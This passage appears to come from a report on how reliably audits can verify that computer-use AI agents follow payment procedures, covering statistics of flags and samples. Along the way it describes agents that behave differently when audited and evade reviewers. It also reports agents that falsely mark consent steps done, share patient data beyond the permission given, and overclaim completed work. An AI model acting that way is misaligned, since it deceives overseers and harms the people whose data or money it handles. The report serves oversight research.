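The general formulas follow from Bayes' theorem. If v is the share of runs that break the procedure, m the share of violations that the audit misses, and f the share of good runs that it flags, then

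P(violation, given a flag) = (1 − m)v / [(1 − m)v + f(1 − v)]

P(violation, given a pass) = mv / [mv + (1 − f)(1 − v)]

If only 1% of runs break the procedure, the same verifier catches 8 of the 10 violations in 1,000 runs and raises about 287 false alarms, so only about 3% of its flags are correct. Of the runs it passes, 0.3% are violations, but this rate is low mainly because 99% of all runs followed the procedure to begin with.

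If 1% of runs contain a violation, the audit can flag no more than about 0.8% of good runs for half its flags to be correct. A rule checker that compares payments with the accounting server's approval records might achieve that rate, but a language model asked for a general opinion of the run probably would not.

The share of flagged runs is also a poor estimate of how many runs broke the procedure. The verifier flags 43% of runs when the true rate is 28%, and almost 30% when the true rate is 1%. An auditor who knows the error rates can correct for this:

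v = (share of runs flagged − f) / (1 − m − f)

With 43.3% of runs flagged, the formula gives an estimated violation rate of (0.433 − 0.29) / 0.51, or 28%. But when violations are rare, the estimate is sensitive to small errors in f. If the verifier flags 29.5% of runs, the estimate is 1% when f is 29% and 2.9% when f is 28%. The published error rates came from 106 runs, far too few to measure f to within one percentage point.

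An average error rate can also hide large differences between rules. An audit might catch nearly every missing approval but miss almost every case where an agent ticked "matched" without comparing any figures. A pass would then be strong evidence that somebody approved the payment but weak evidence that the agent checked the invoice. The company should measure m and f separately for each important rule.

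### What 300 clean runs prove

A company may care less about one run than about how often the agent breaks the procedure. Suppose it draws 300 runs at random from a year's work, and careful reviewers find no violations. If 1% of the year's runs were violations, the chance of drawing 300 clean ones would be

0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.049, or about 5%

If reviewers find no violations in about 300 runs, the company can say with 95% confidence that the violation rate is below about 1%, provided the reviewers missed nothing. For n clean runs, the upper limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is roughly 3/n, so lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 clean runs. A rate just under 1% would still mean nearly 1,000 violations among 100,000 invoices.

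If the reviewers miss 20% of violations, the limit rises from 1% to about 1.2%, and the company needs 373 clean runs to bring it back to 1%. A larger sample doesn't help with violations that leave no evidence, such as those that occur during gaps in the recording, because the reviewers would miss all of them.

The runs also have to test the rule being audited. If only 30 of the 300 invoices are above €10,000, the agent has only 30 chances to skip a compulsory second approval. Finding no violation among them shows only that the agent skips that approval in less than about 9.5% of large invoices. An auditor who cares mostly about approvals should draw all 300 runs from the large invoices.

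Repeating a few test cases cannot replace a random sample, because agents tend to repeat their mistakes. In *BABA-Bench*, models broke a permission rule at least once in 256 model-case combinations, and in 68% of those they did so in at least two of three runs. An agent that handles one test invoice correctly 300 times may therefore still fail on the next supplier's invoice. Changing the model version or its instructions also requires a new sample.

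The calculation is not valid for an agent that behaves differently when it is audited. Suppose an agent skips the second approval in 10% of ordinary runs but never when it can tell that a reviewer will check its work. All 300 audited runs will be clean, and so will the next 3,000. These runs are a random sample of the agent's behaviour under audit, so they can't be used to estimate how often it skips the approval in ordinary runs.

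The company can reduce this problem by recording every run the same way and choosing which ones to review only after they finish. The agent then can't tell during a run whether a reviewer will examine that run. But it might recognise a staged test, for example because the supplier doesn't exist. It might also follow the procedure only because it detects the recorder, in which case the result holds only while the recorder is on. Or it might break rules in ways that it predicts reviewers will miss. Checking every payment on the accounting server against the approval records would not depend on which runs the company samples or what the agent's screen shows.

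### What a trace can support

An audit trail is good for finding out whether certain patterns are present or absent in the recorded events, as van der Aalst and de Medeiros describe. An auditor can use it to check whether a payment came before the matching, but needs other evidence to interpret that as carelessness by the agent.

| Claim about a €14,000 invoice | Can the records establish it? |
|---|---|
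| The payment came after the second approval | Yes, if the server logged both times |
| The purchase order was on the screen before the payment | Yes, from a screenshot |
| Nobody approved the payment | Only if the records would have captured any approval |
| The agent made no other changes | Not from the screen alone |
| The agent compared the figures with care | No, though a test can provide evidence |
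| The agent skipped the approval on purpose | No |
| €10,000 is a sensible limit | No |

It is harder to show that an approval never happened than to show that it did. One reliable record proves that it happened, but a log with no such record is weak evidence that it didn't if the approver could have used an unrecorded channel. *BABA-Bench* could grade missing permissions with confidence because every exchange took place inside its simulation, but few companies have such a complete record.

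One of its cases also shows that an agent can record a step as complete without having done it. A patient wanted a mobility scooter and allowed the agent to contact a primary care office. The agent then ticked a box on the consent form to confirm that the patient had reviewed when the permission would end and how to withdraw it, though it had never asked the patient about either. It later gave the patient's details to a wheelchair clinic, citing the permission for the primary care office. Sixteen runs reached every required outcome in this case, and in all 16 the agent made the same false statement on the form.

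An event log of such a run would list consent, a completed form and a booking, in a plausible order. The equivalent for invoices is a ticked "matched" box. A screenshot of the invoice and the purchase order side by side shows that the agent had access to the figures, but not that it compared them. To test whether it does, the auditor could plant an invoice whose price differs from the purchase order and see whether the agent stops. If the agent repeatedly pays mismatched invoices, its ticks are not evidence that the figures match. If it stops, the auditor has evidence that it compares the prices, which an ordinary trace would not have provided.

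The agent's own account is weak evidence too. Reviewers in the same study read the final summary of nearly every run. In 717 summaries, the agent clearly claimed the work was complete, but in 233 of those runs (32%) it had not reached every required outcome.

Intent is even harder to establish. In the study's comparison of successful runs by the same model on the same case, the runs that broke a rule were six steps longer on average. This makes it unlikely that agents generally break rules to save effort, but it does not explain why a particular agent skipped an approval. The agent may have misread the amount, lost track of the rule or decided to ignore it, and all three could produce the same clicks. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their method also cannot detect flawed reasoning that happens to produce correct behaviour.

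Experts also follow unwritten norms. An experienced clerk might telephone a supplier whose bank details had just changed, even if the manual does not mention it. An agent that pays without calling can still pass the audit, because a pass establishes only that the agent followed the approved workflow.

Even if every invoice passes, the audit may not have checked all the written rules. In an example from *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (2025), a shopping agent completes its task but breaks two limits by buying more than one cake and spending more than $200. Each purchase might look acceptable on its own, so a checker has to add them up. If a company limits what it pays one supplier in a day, the auditor has to add up that day's payments to the supplier before passing any of the invoices.

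### From a flag to a finding

Financial auditors have a routine for deciding what a deviation means. In their chapter of van der Aalst and Carmona's handbook, Jans and Eulerich sort deviations into three classes and illustrate them with a purchasing process:

| Deviation | Share of cases | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody gave the second approval twice | 21% | Exception: a departure that carries no risk |
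| Nobody recorded the arrival of the goods | 16% | Potential compliance issue |
| The company paid straight after creating the order | 10% | Anomaly: no innocent explanation comes to mind |

For the missing arrivals, the auditor looks for an explanation that the data can test. For example, the company may have bought services, which never arrive at a warehouse. The auditor checks every case without an arrival and clears those that were for services. The auditor then tests other explanations on the remaining cases until every case is either an exception or an anomaly.

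The same routine would work for an agent that paid a €14,000 invoice with no second approval in the log. A manager may have approved the invoice by email because the approval system was down. The auditor should find the email, check who sent it and when, and clear the run only if the workflow allows approval by email. If the auditor didn't require this evidence, a plausible story would be enough to excuse any violation.

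This takes time, and Jans and Eulerich warn that several hundred or even thousands of deviations can lead auditors to return to examining a sample. The verifier in the earlier example flagged 433 of 1,000 runs. At ten minutes per flag, a person would need about 72 hours to review them and would spend nearly half of that time on runs with nothing wrong.

In a 2012 case study in the financial sector, researchers used conformance checking to audit the security requirements of an ordinary business process and could verify the vast majority of them. But one class of requirements required process discovery, and the analysis took a lot of manual work. Screen recordings would add to that work.

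Other people, such as an external auditor who signs off the company's accounts, may want to rely on the result. The handbook lists questions that such an auditor would need to ask about an internal team's process mining, including which data went into the log, which filters the team applied and how it treated unfinished cases. For a computer-use agent, the answers should also cover the recorder's settings, the version of the labelling model and its instructions. A finding of "no deviations" means little if the team filtered out every incomplete case first.

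### Evidence for the whole chain

No published study seems to have tested the whole audit process on computer-use agents, which involves identifying activities from recorded screens, separating them into cases, and reaching a verdict on whether they follow an approved workflow. Existing work covers parts of this process.

Elkoussy and Perez come closest in method, but their agents call tools by name. Cho and colleagues suggest using their discovered models for safety auditing, but those models contain no approved procedure.

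Other researchers start from the screen for a different purpose. *OmegaUse-SOP* derives procedures from an expert's recordings and adds a check to each step so that an agent can reproduce the work. An auditor could reuse those checks, but someone would first have to test how often they miss a violation. *LegacyWorld* checks the result, and Jiang and colleagues' Task Model Induction does not include a comparison with an approved workflow.

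Multiplying the published accuracy figures for each part of the chain does not give the accuracy of the whole, because the parts were tested on different material, including kitchen videos, spreadsheet sessions and simulated logs. Errors in one part can also cause errors in another, since a wrong label can cause even a perfect rule checker to return the wrong result.

Researchers could test audit verdicts directly by setting up an accounting program, having agents pay several hundred test invoices, and arranging for some runs to break the procedure in known ways. The server's records and the researchers' notes would show what happened. An audit team would receive the recordings, but not the notes, and return its verdicts.

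The number of planted violations would limit what the researchers could conclude from the test. If the audit caught all of 60 skipped approvals, they could say with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than about 5% of them. To show that it misses fewer than 1%, the audit would have to catch all of about 300. The researchers would need a separate set of the same size for payments made before matching, because catching one kind of violation is weak evidence that the audit catches another. Some runs should also include a payment that the agent makes through another program, with no click on the screen, to test whether the audit detects it.
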